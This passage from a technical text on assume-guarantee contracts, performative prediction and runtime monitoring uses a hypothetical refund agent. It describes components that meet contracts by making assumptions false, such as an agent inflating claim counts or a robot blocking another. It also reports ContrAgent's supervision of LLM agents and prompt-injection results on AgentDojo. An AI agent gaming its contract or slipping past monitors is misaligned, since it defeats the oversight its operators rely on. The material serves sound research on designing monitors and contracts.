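A component can meet the contract "if A then G" by making A false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises a team's owners that the team will win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard at winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. The assumption that nobody gets injured is endogenous, meaning its truth depends on what the component does.

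The refund agent once had a similar opportunity, because its contract assumed at most 12,500 claims in a day (A5) before the engineers capped the number of daily decisions. On a day with 10,000 claims, the agent could have asked 3,000 customers to file theirs again with a better photograph. The count would then have been 13,000, and the agent could have paid every false claim without breaking its contract. This could happen without anyone intending it if engineers choose between versions of an agent by how often each one meets the contract, because a version that asks for many photographs will do well.

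### Meeting a contract by obstruction

Bloem and colleagues also give an example in which a program must grant every request in the next step. The contract assumes that the environment always eventually makes another request, and that it does not repeat a request before receiving a grant. A program that never grants anything meets this contract, because after the first request the environment must either repeat the request without having received a grant or stop making requests forever, and either violates an assumption.

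A stricter reading of the contract, like Abadi and Lamport's rule for circular contracts, rules this program out because the program misses its first grant before the environment has violated its assumption. As with circular contracts, though, this works only for guarantees that fail at a definite moment. If the contract requires only that each request *eventually* receives a grant, the program never misses a deadline, and it can again satisfy the contract by doing nothing.

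Software that builds controllers from contracts regularly finds such solutions. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of six cells, in two rows of three, where two robots can change rows only in the middle column. The contract requires the first robot to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. It assumes that the second robot keeps visiting the other two corners, because the first robot could not complete its task if the second parked in the middle.

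The first robot starts in the lower right corner and the second in the lower left. A sensible controller would let the second robot go up to its upper right corner, then send the first robot up through the middle and on to the upper left. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a controller that waits until the second robot has gone up, then moves the first robot into the lower left corner and leaves it there forever. The second robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the first robot has met its contract without reaching the upper left. If the second robot does not move right away at the start, the first one parks in the middle passage instead.

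### Leaving the environment a way to comply

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called non-conflictingness, which says that whatever has happened so far, the environment must still have some way to meet its assumption. In the notation used for contracts, where M is the set of traces the component can produce, every finite beginning of a trace in M must also be the beginning of some trace in M ∩ A. The parked robot violates this requirement because once it is parked in the lower left corner, the second robot can never get there. A controller that meets both the contract and this requirement delivers the guarantee in any environment that satisfies its assumption unless prevented from doing so.

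The extra requirement adds little computation. For a maze or machine with n states, the usual algorithm for contracts of this type nests three repeated calculations, and the new one nests four. The time for d nested levels grows at most as n^⌈d/2⌉, which is n² for both three and four levels, although one program may still run more slowly than the other in practice.

Non-conflictingness cannot be written as a condition on single traces, as an ordinary guarantee can. Suppose the first robot stays in the lower left corner forever and the second never comes near it. The first robot's controller might be one that never leaves the corner, or one that would have left as soon as the second robot approached. Both produce the same trace, but only the first controller blocks the other robot. Majumdar and colleagues show this formally with a set of traces that has the property but loses it when they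 delete all but one trace. A condition on single traces would survive the deletion, because the remaining trace would still satisfy it. So an auditor who has only the logs can't check for non-conflictingness, and needs the controller itself or a way to test it.

A simpler precaution is to apply one of the earlier tests for a usable assumption, that some environment can satisfy it whatever the component does. Software can check this by swapping the roles of component and environment, but Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, and many useful assumptions would fail it. Another option is to repair the assumption, as Ehlers and Raman did for their two robots in a grid. They let the assumption also count as satisfied whenever the second robot was in the top row, where the first had been able to trap it. The first robot could still do its job, but could no longer make the assumption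 false from any position.

For contracts that involve people, however, non-conflictingness is a weak requirement, because the environment only has to be *able* to comply. A refund agent that pays every false claim meets it with respect to A1 because customers can still be honest, even though more of them will probably lie once they learn that false claims get paid.

### How a laxer check attracts false claims

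Suppose the retailer plans to relax the agent's check to refuse fewer honest customers, and the agent would then pay 25% of false claims instead of 20%. At last year's rate of 2% false claims, the agent would receive 200 false claims on a day with 10,000 claims and pay 50 of them, the most G1 allows.

But the 2% was measured while the agent was paying 20%. Suppose, again for illustration, that the share of false claims is 1% plus 0.05 times the fraction of false claims that the agent pays:

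| Fraction of false claims paid | Paid per day if 2% of claims are false | Share of false claims once people respond | Paid per day once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 20% | 40 | 2% | 40 |
| 25% | 50 | 2.25% | 56 |
| 30% | 60 | 2.5% | 75 |

At 25%, the agent pays about 56 false claims a day and breaks G1. The arithmetic behind the predicted 50 was correct and the 2% was measured accurately, but the retailer treated the share of false claims as a fact about its customers, when it was partly a result of the agent's own policy. This effect can also help the retailer. A stricter check that pays only 10% reduces false payments to 15 a day, compared with the 20 that the same calculation would predict.

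*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of this problem for models that make predictions about people. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. The theory's central idea is the distribution map D(θ), which gives, for each model θ, the distribution of the data an organization will see once it uses that model. In the retailer's case, θ is the fraction of false claims paid, and the map includes the formula for the share of false claims.

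People can change a system's environment by responding to the system, even when they aren't trying to exploit it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest way home from a concert. If enough drivers follow the advice, that road fills up and is no longer the fastest. An approver who becomes less attentive because the agent is usually right is also changing the environment in this way.

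### When retraining settles

Organizations usually deal with changing data by retraining, or fitting the model again to the latest data. If the model changes the data, the new model will change them again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining would return the same model. A stable model is not necessarily the optimal one, which is the model that does best when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Finding the optimal model is harder because the organization has to know how people would respond to models it has never used.

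They prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The loss is the number that retraining minimizes, such as the average squared error. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. Retraining therefore settles if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If ε is γ/β or more, or if the loss lacks the required shape, retraining may never settle.

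Both outcomes occur in a simplified form of retraining. Each quarter, the retailer measures the share of false claims and adjusts the check so that the agent would pay exactly 50 false claims a day at that share. With the response in the table, the fraction of false claims paid goes from 25% to 22.2%, then 23.7%, then 22.9%, and approaches 23.2%. The number paid each day goes from 56 to 47, then 52, then 49, so the retailer breaks G1 every other quarter, by less each time.

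Now suppose the share stays at 2% until the agent pays more than 22% of false claims, at which point a fraud ring joins in and raises it to 4%. The retailer sets the fraction at 25%, the ring arrives, and the agent pays 100 false claims a day. The retailer then halves the fraction to 12.5%. The ring leaves, the agent pays only 25 false claims a day, and the retailer raises the fraction back to 25%, so the cycle repeats indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues give another example, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

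Sudden jumps are common because organizations often act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin's public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A 2025 study found that students' actual chances of graduating jump at that cutoff, so a small change in the prediction can greatly change the outcome.

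*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when people respond strongly enough to a model to push εβ/γ slightly above 1, finding a stable model by any method, not just retraining, is as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Researchers do not expect to be able to solve that problem efficiently. The result holds even when the loss is a simple square and the data shift in proportion to the model. An organization can push εβ/γ below 1 by adding a penalty that keeps the model from changing much, but the penalty may also eliminate the good solutions.

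Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by letting the organization choose at random among several models. They use learning methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and prove that choosing with equal probability among all the models such a method produces is approximately stable, however people respond. In the example with the endless 1, 0, 1, 0, no single forecast is stable. But choosing with equal probability between a forecast just below 0.5 and one just above it is nearly stable, because no fixed forecast would have had a noticeably lower average error on the resulting outcomes.

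This is a strong mathematical result, but the retailer can't rely on it for G1. Stability means only that retraining would bring no improvement, and with a stable model the retailer might still pay 80 false claims a day. With a mixture of models, the result concerns their average, whereas G1 has to hold even on days when the laxest one is running. Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that the basic theory has no memory, meaning that it treats people as reacting to each model as if it were the first. Fraudsters who learned a trick under last year's model will still know it this year. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to settings with memory, but the extended result is also about stability.

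### Evidence that people adapt

The clearest experimental evidence comes from Kenya, where many lenders set credit limits according to how people use their phones. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use. In some weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants it classified as, for example, high earners. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the classification rule. Standard machine-learning rules performed 23% worse on average when participants knew them.

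The researchers had also measured how easily people could change each behaviour. They paid randomly chosen participants for single actions, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. For every cent offered per action, participants sent about 25 more texts a week, but called only 0.5 more people during working hours. They then built a rule that accounts for manipulation. In their model, a person who gains β for each extra unit of a behaviour, and whose cost of changing it is c/2 times the square of the change, shifts it by β/c. The rule therefore gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to manipulate, such as texting. Disclosing this rule reduced its performance by only about 8%.

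The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Phone use predicted some of the traits poorly to begin with, and explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The participants played for small weekly rewards, while someone who needs a loan has more reason to learn the rule and more time to do it. On the other hand, the researchers discussed ways of changing each behaviour with every participant, which a lender would not do.

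Colombia provides evidence on a much larger scale. From 1994 its municipalities interviewed poor households and gave each family a score from 0 to 100, and urban families with 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined about 18 million urban records. The government explained the formula to local officials some time after July 1997. From 1998 on, far fewer people scored just above 47 than at or just below it, and the gap grew until 2003. National household surveys, which nobody had a reason to manipulate, showed no such gap.

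Camacho and Conover also found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same place and month. Of these, 97% had scores below the cutoff, compared with about half of the respondents in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. The researchers attribute much of this to local politicians looking for votes, since the drop was larger where elections were closer. A contract author who considered only how claimants might respond would have missed the officials who entered the data. At the retailer, the equivalent would be a customer service employee who knows which words get a claim accepted.

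Even asking a question can change what people report. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report them by 16% in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer.

Evidence from road traffic is similar but harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews several studies of how people drive near automated cars. In a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when the other car was automated, which the researchers attributed to drivers exploiting its cautious style. Wen and colleagues found shorter following times behind automated cars in records from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. Short following distances alone don't prove exploitation, because drivers may also follow an automated car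 more closely because it brakes smoothly. Under either explanation, if engineers measure how closely people cut in front of human drivers and use the result as an assumption in an automated car's safety contract, the assumption may be false once the car is on the road.

The economist Adam Millard-Ball predicted from game theory that if automated cars always yield, other road users will do best to always go first. This effect should grow as the cars become more common and people learn what to expect from them, so it might not show up in a pilot study with only a few cars.

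### Writing the response into the contract

The retailer can avoid the mistake in its calculation by stating the assumption as a response to the agent's policy, not as a fixed number:

- A1 (revised): if the agent pays a fraction f of false claims, at most 1% + 0.05·f of the day's claims are false.

The agent can no longer make the assumption false merely by changing f, because the assumption already states what follows from each value. The agent decides up to 12,500 claims on its busiest days, so G1 requires

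12,500 · f · (0.01 + 0.05·f) ≤ 50,

which is true up to f = 20%. The retailer therefore has no room to relax the check at all. If it lowered the cap to 10,000 claims a day, it could pay up to about 23%.

The revised assumption requires more evidence than the old one. Records from a period when the agent always paid 20% of false claims provide only one point on the curve, which is not enough to estimate its slope. The retailer has to vary f deliberately, as the researchers in Kenya varied their payments, and compare the results.

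A small variation would be hard to detect, because investigators would have to examine about 52,000 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 2% false claims from 2.25% in a standard test. A large variation in a small group is more practical. Suppose the agent pays 60% of false claims in a group that files 500 claims a day, and 20% everywhere else. If the formula is right, 4% of the group's claims will be false, and investigators will need only about 1,100 claims from each group to detect the difference. On an ordinary day, the agent would pay 12 false claims in the group and 38 elsewhere, a total of 50, so the experiment would stay within G1. But testing only two values of f would not reveal a step in the true curve, such as one caused by a fraud ring that arrives when f reaches 22%. The retailer would need to test several values to find it.

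If the retailer assigns individual customers at random to the strict or lax group, someone in the lax group may tell friends in the strict one that false claims succeed. False claims would then increase in both groups, and comparing them would hide the effect. Assigning whole regions or countries is better because people who exchange advice would mostly be in the same group, but a few regions provide much weaker evidence than thousands of independent customers.

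The test must also last long enough for people to learn. In Colombia the drop at the cutoff was still growing five years after it appeared, so a two-week pilot would have shown almost nothing. The retailer should release a new version in stages, say to one region, then to a quarter of customers, then to all, and measure the share of false claims at each stage. It should also keep some regions on the old version throughout. If false claims increase equally everywhere, the cause is probably outside the system, such as an economic crisis or a new fraud tool. If they increase only where the new version is running, that version is probably the cause.

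Changing people's behaviour conflicts with measuring it. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) illustrates this with data on job seekers. Assigning more of them to training changes their prospects but also makes it harder to learn reliably about the population. If the retailer changed the check often, every estimate would describe customers who were still reacting to the previous version.

Some adaptation is visible without an experiment. If customers have learned that refunds above 200 euros go to a human approver, claims will cluster just below that amount, as scores did at 47 in Colombia. If the retailer sells as many items for 190 to 200 euros as for 200 to 210, but receives 300 claims a day in the lower range and 100 in the upper, some customers are probably keeping their claims below the threshold. Prices are the comparison because customers set the amount of a claim but not the price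 of the goods. This method can't detect customers who lie more often at every price.

### Limiting the system's influence

The retailer can also reduce the agent's ability to affect whether its own assumptions hold. It can add guarantees that forbid direct effects. For example, the contract could require the agent to send the approver at most 60 cases a day and never to ask a customer to file the same claim twice. Engineers can enforce these guarantees in software because they cover the agent's own actions.

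Indirect effects through incentives are harder to forbid, but the retailer can reduce them. As in the Kenyan experiment, the agent can rely more on evidence that is hard to fake, such as the returned item, and less on a convincing story. The retailer can also limit how quickly the policy changes. If f rises by at most one percentage point a quarter, the formula predicts only five more false claims a day, and the retailer can stop before the next step if it finds more. Changing the policy slowly works for gradual responses, but it gives no warning of a fraud ring that arrives all at once.

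Many companies instead keep their rules secret and update them often. Björkegren and colleagues object that secrecy fails once people work out the rule or a regulator requires its disclosure, and that the repeated updates may never settle. EU data protection law, for example, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions. Secrecy may still slow fraudsters down, and the retailer has no reason to publish its exact thresholds. But the register should identify any assumption that is true only while customers don't know the rule, and record when someone last checked whether the rule was circulating online.

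How much of this a company needs depends on how strongly it affects people's behaviour, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls "performative power". A small shop's customers may never bother to learn how it decides refunds. If a platform with millions of users makes the same decisions, some people will study them for a living, and the platform should expect its earlier estimates to be wrong after every change it makes.

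## Checking assumptions while the system runs

The retailer can't use an estimate of how often an assumption holds to tell whether it holds now. If the policy service starts returning the wrong limit at noon, the retailer needs to know that afternoon rather than at the next quarterly estimate. A monitor can detect such a failure while the system runs, but only if the failure changes something the monitor receives.

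### Building a monitor

Suppose the retailer assumes that the approver decides every case within two working days, counting the day the case arrives. To build a monitor for this, its engineers first choose the events that the monitor will receive. Three are enough: the agent sends a case to the approver, the approver decides it, and a working day ends. The engineers then write the assumption as a formula about these events, and software compiles the formula into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as events arrive. For a single case, the automaton starts in the state "waiting":

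| State | If the approver decides | If a working day ends | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | decided in time | one day gone | undecided |
| one day gone | decided in time | too late | undecided |
| decided in time | no change | no change | true |
| too late | no change | no change | false |

The monitor runs one copy of this automaton for each case and returns a verdict after every event. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines three verdicts. A property is true if it holds however the trace continues, false if it fails however the trace continues, and undecided otherwise. True and false verdicts are therefore permanent. An undecided property could still fail, so a dashboard that shows it as a green light will mislead people.

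### Never, eventually and by Friday

Some assumptions can only ever get one of the two permanent verdicts, and some can get neither:

| Assumption | Can a finite trace show it is false? | Can a finite trace show it is true? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy service never returns a wrong limit | yes | no |
| The bank eventually confirms this refund | no | yes |
| However often the finance staff have checked the limits, they will check them again | no | no |
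| The approver decides this case within two working days | yes | yes |

One wrong limit refutes the first assumption, but no number of correct limits can confirm it, because the next could be wrong. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) notes that the automaton for this kind of property has no state with the verdict "true". A confirmation from the bank proves the second assumption, but silence can never refute it, because the bank could still confirm the refund later.

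The monitor never reaches a verdict on the third assumption. Bollig calls a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still produce a permanent verdict, and the third assumption fails this test. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) reports that most published examples of properties about what must eventually happen fail a test of this kind, and that no simple rule about the form of a formula can identify all the ones that fail.

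Engineers can still build a monitor for such a property, but Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, warn that it may enter a state where it can never reach a verdict. Suppose the assumption is that the finance staff either check the limits tomorrow or check them infinitely often. If they check tomorrow, the assumption is true. If they don't, nothing that happens later can settle it. The monitor should report this state separately, because otherwise it looks like an ordinary "undecided".

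Adding a deadline to the assumption solves the problem. "The finance staff check the limits every working day" becomes false on the first working day without a check. But an assumption with a deadline is stronger than one without, and so more likely to be false. If the staff miss a Monday and check on Tuesday, the retailer gets an alarm even though the staff may well keep checking forever. The engineers should therefore base the deadline on the guarantee, by working out how long the limits could go unchecked before somebody loses money.

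### When the monitor receives a different input

Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, use a monitor to strengthen the contract itself:

(A ⇒ G) and (not A ⇒ alarm).

Ideally, the component delivers its guarantee when the assumption holds, and a monitor alerts someone when the assumption fails. This would rule out silent failures, but reliable alerts are hard to achieve because other software may change the monitor's input before the monitor receives it.

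Sokolsky and colleagues use the example of a program that calculates the distance travelled from a list of GPS points. The contract assumes that each point is on its own line and consists of a time, a latitude and a longitude, with the times in order. They wrote two versions of the program, one that reads one number after another and ignores line breaks, and one that reads a whole line and takes the first three numbers. The same monitor works with both versions, and checks that each number is within its permitted range and that the times never go backwards.

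Suppose an upgraded sensor adds an altitude to each line. The first version reads the altitude as the next point's time, and the monitor will probably raise repeated alarms as numbers fall outside their ranges. The second version ignores the fourth number and still calculates the right distance. If the line breaks disappear instead, the first version is unaffected, but the second reads the entire journey as one line, uses only the first point and returns a wrong distance. The monitor raises no alarm because that point is valid.

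Before deployment, Sokolsky and colleagues prove that no input that satisfies the contract's assumption can trigger an alarm. They cannot prove the converse here, that every harmful violation triggers an alarm. Engineers can find the violations the monitor would miss by comparing the inputs it accepts with those the contract allows, but it is harder to tell which of these violations are harmful. In this case, adding the number of points to the end of the file would let the monitor detect missing points.

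The retailer could make a similar mistake with A2. Suppose the agent stores each reply from the policy service for an hour to save time. The finance department lowers the limit from 200 euros to 150, and the service immediately starts returning 150. A monitor that checks the service's replies finds nothing wrong, while the agent keeps using the stored limit of 200. The monitor should check the limit that the agent applied to each claim.

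### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies these methods to AI agents that call tools, such as a program that issues refunds. The paper's system, ContrAgent, sits between the agent and its tools and tests every call against a fixed vocabulary of conditions, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, how often it did so, whether an amount is below a limit, or whether a tool's reply contains certain text. The tests are deterministic because they don't use a language model.

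Each condition belongs either to the agent or to its environment. The agent decides which tools it calls and with what amounts. Tool replies, user messages and permissions come from the environment. An assumption may contain only environment conditions, while a guarantee may contain both. In one of the paper's examples, the contract assumes that a policy service provides valid authorization information, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. ContrAgent tracks the assumption and the guarantee separately and combines the results into one of three verdicts:

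| Verdict | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | permanently violated | not considered |
| FAIL | not permanently violated | permanently violated |
| ACTIVE | not permanently violated | not permanently violated |

If the agent proposed a refund of 50 dollars when the limit was 42, the verdict would be FAIL, and ContrAgent would block the call before any money moved. Depending on the contract, ContrAgent can also redirect a call to a safer tool or refer it to a person. The agent receives a short explanation, such as that it must check the policy first, and can try again. If a tool's reply violates an assumption, ContrAgent can withhold the reply from the agent, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

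Some guarantees require the agent to do something later, such as confirm each refund to the customer. These guarantees remain ACTIVE while the action is pending. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of anything outstanding, and the verdict becomes FAIL if the agent still does not do it. The end of the session acts as a deadline, so "eventually" causes less trouble here than in a system that runs forever.

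A reviewer of old records should check whether the assumption or the guarantee was violated first, as Abadi and Lamport's stricter reading of contracts requires. Suppose the agent refunds 50 dollars against the limit of 42, and ten minutes later the policy service returns an invalid reply. The final verdict on the session is IDLE, although the agent broke its guarantee while the assumption still held.

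Xiao and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks. The only one with live agents was SOPBench, where an agent has to follow written procedures in seven kinds of customer service, such as banking and hotels. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the average results were:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedures | 91% | 32% | none |
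| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The other two methods also blocked most forbidden tasks but stopped many permitted ones. With a weaker model, putting the procedures in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks under every method, and with ContrAgent it completed 68% of them.

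A second test on the same benchmark gave less favourable results. Xiao and colleagues ran the contracts over recorded sessions from 23 models, including 5,435 sessions in which the agent had done something unsafe. The contracts detected 75% of the unsafe sessions overall and 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed quarter to violations that the contracts did not cover, since correcting the most influential measurement raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Better measurement would therefore hardly help, and detecting the rest would require more contracts.

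AgentDojo tests whether text planted by an attacker, for example in an email, can steer an agent into a harmful action. ContrAgent checked recorded AgentDojo sessions and blocked calls whose target came from a tool's reply and was not among the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, the share of successful attacks fell from 18% to 5.3%. With GPT-4o it fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. A filter based on a language model did better, at 6.8%, and let the agent complete as many ordinary tasks, but it took about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 for ContrAgent. ContrAgent also used the benchmark's lists of legitimate targets, which a company would have to compile for itself.

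On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, the share of tasks that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts was between 25% and 60%, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required it to break none of 37 procedural rules, the share fell to zero. One rule, which forbids an agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn, caused nearly all of the drop. Without that rule, the share was 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. A count of violations therefore means little unless it is broken down by rule.

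These scores all measure how well ContrAgent judges the agent's behaviour, not how well it detects a failed assumption about the environment, which is what the retailer most needs to know about A1 and A4.

### Combining several uncertain signs

No automaton can decide A1 from the claims alone. For such assumptions, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) replaces the verdict with a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the assumption holds given the observations so far. In one example, a simulated underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it.

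The vehicle is first proved safe under certain assumptions, which are then split into parts that can be monitored. One part is that the vehicle's position and heading lie in a region from which safety was proved. The other is that the vehicle moves as the model predicts, which fails if a fin gets stuck. A logical formula combines the parts, in this case by requiring both to hold. The formula must imply the original assumptions, so it can be stricter than they are but not weaker.

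The researchers then build a monitor for each part of the assumption. The first tracks many possible positions of the vehicle and reports what share of them, weighted by likelihood, lies in the safe region. The second tests whether the last four measurements fit the model. The monitors' raw confidences are often too high or too low, so the researchers calibrate them using recorded runs. When a calibrated monitor reports 80% confidence, the assumption holds 80% of the time.

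The last step is to combine the confidences. If both parts must hold and they are independent, the combined confidence is the product, so 90% and 60% give 54%. An average can be far too high. If one part is certain and the other has a confidence of 10%, the average is 55%, but the probability that both hold is only 10%. If only one of the two parts needs to hold, as with a backup sensor, assuming independence overstates the confidence when both tend to fail together.

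The paper also has a theorem about what happens once the assumptions have failed:

P(safe given that the assumptions are violated) ≤ e₁ + e₂.

Here e₁ limits the share of safe outcomes among real behaviours that the model leaves out, and e₂ limits it among modelled behaviours that violate the assumptions. If they are 5% and 10%, at most 15% of runs are safe once the assumptions have failed. The theorem gives only an upper limit on safety, so it does not guarantee that any run is safe. The limit matters because Ruchkin and colleagues use confidence in the assumptions to predict whether the system will be safe. If most runs stayed safe even after the assumptions failed, low confidence would not indicate danger, and the monitor would raise many needless alarms.

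High confidence in the assumptions is useful even without this theorem. The proof ensures safety whenever the assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that they hold. A second theorem shows that if the monitor overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold, it overestimates the probability of safety by no more than the same amount.

In the case studies, failed assumptions predicted danger. After an assumption failed, only 6% of outcomes were safe for the underwater vehicle, and 18% for a simulated car that had to climb a hill within a time limit. Multiplying the two confidences worked better than relying on either one. The chance that a random safe moment received higher confidence than a random unsafe one was 78% for the car and 82% for the underwater vehicle. With the better single monitor in each case, it was 70% and 80%. But when the researchers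 tuned the car's monitors to be more cautious, some confidences above 90% became less cautious. They suggest using such a monitor as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

The retailer would find this harder. In the earlier example, the agent stayed within G1 on four of the ten days when an assumption failed, so a failed assumption is a much weaker predictor of a broken guarantee than it was for the underwater vehicle. Calibration is also a problem because it requires enough days on which A1 is known to have failed, and a quarter might include only one or two.

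### Checking a neural network's outputs

An assumption about a neural network can sometimes be used to check its outputs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

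Nobody could prove that the network's estimates would be right in all weather and light, so the researchers left the network out of the analysis and computed the weakest assumption about its outputs, working backwards from the unsafe states. The result is an automaton that accepts a sequence of estimates only if the aircraft stays safe. For example, if the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and the first estimate makes the controller steer right, the next estimate must make it steer left. Any other estimate violates the assumption, and the system stops.

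This monitor is much smaller than the model of the controller and the aircraft. In the coarsest version, which divides the distance from the centre line into three intervals, the monitor has 7 states and the model has 99. With 101 intervals, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709. A model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a model, confirmed that the aircraft could not violate either safety limit while the monitor was in use. The proof relies on the simplified models of the controller and the aircraft, but not on the accuracy of the network.

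A less accurate network makes the system stop more often. Using error rates from 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated how likely the network was to violate the assumption over time. The probability approached 1 on longer journeys for both networks they compared, though more slowly for the more accurate one. Some of these stops would be unnecessary, because the aircraft's true position is unavailable during operation and the monitor has to reject any sequence of the network's estimates that might be dangerous.

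### How many alarms are real

A monitor with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose the retailer monitors 100,000 customer sessions, and an assumption fails in 1 per 1,000 of them. The monitor detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other sessions. It then detects 95 of the 100 failures and raises 1,998 false alarms in the remaining 99,900 sessions. The share of alarms that are real is

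95 / (95 + 1,998) = 95 / 2,093 = 4.5%.

Investigating all 2,093 alarms would take about 174 hours at five minutes each. The staff would probably stop taking the alarms seriously, as users did with permission prompts. If the monitor blocked actions automatically, 1,998 customers would have to wait for no reason.

Better detection would hardly help, because a monitor that found all 100 failures would still raise 2,098 alarms, 1,998 of them false. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% of sessions would make about half of the alarms real. The retailer could also run a second check on every alarm. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 90 real alarms and 40 false ones would remain. The retailer would then miss about 10 failures instead of 5.

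Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain so many failures. On R-Judge, the fourth benchmark used to test ContrAgent, 301 of the 571 recorded sessions are unsafe. ContrAgent found 87% of these, and 97% of its alarms were correct, which implies false alarms in about 3% of safe sessions. If one session in a thousand were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

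### Whether the alarm comes in time

To prevent harm, an alarm has to leave enough time for a response:

detection delay + response time < time to harm.

Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, tested runtime checking of an assumption with a simulated delivery robot. They proved that the robot would stop before hitting anything if no obstacle moved faster than 0.2 metres per second, and added a monitor that brakes the robot when it detects a faster obstacle. The monitor kept the robot safe in some situations that the proof did not cover. But the robot still collided with obstacles when they moved too fast, or when it reacted only to those very close to it.

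For example, suppose the robot needs two seconds and half a metre to stop. An obstacle approaching at 0.2 metres per second covers 0.4 metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking at least 0.9 metres away. At 0.5 metres per second, the obstacle covers one metre, so the robot needs 1.5 metres. If the robot reacts only to obstacles within 1.2 metres, it will hit this one even though the monitor correctly detects the violation.

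The retailer's refunds leave overnight, which gives it at most a day to act:

| Assumption that fails | Time until the retailer finds out | Time until it loses money |
|---|---|---|
| A2: the policy service returns the limits in force | one minute | overnight |
| A1: at most 2% of claims are false | a week, while investigators examine a sample | overnight |
| A4: customers' AI agents report truthfully | a month or more, once goods come back | overnight |

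Only the alarm for A2 can come before the first loss. The other alarms limit how long the losses continue. If false claims double, the 40 extra false payments a day add up to 280 in a week and 1,200 in a month.

Bollig describes systems in which an error is itself invisible but may have visible consequences. In one, a visible signal always follows the error two steps later. In another, the signal always comes but can take any length of time, so no fixed waiting period is long enough to rule out an error. In a third, runs with the error look exactly like runs without it, so no monitor can ever detect it, and an approver's mistake is often of this kind.

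Reducing false alarms can delay detection. Suppose the monitor for A2 raises an alarm only after two wrong limits in a row. If the errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 2% per check falls to 0.04%, but the alarm comes a minute later. That delay is worthwhile for refunds that leave overnight, but would not be for a robot two seconds from a collision.

### What monitors miss

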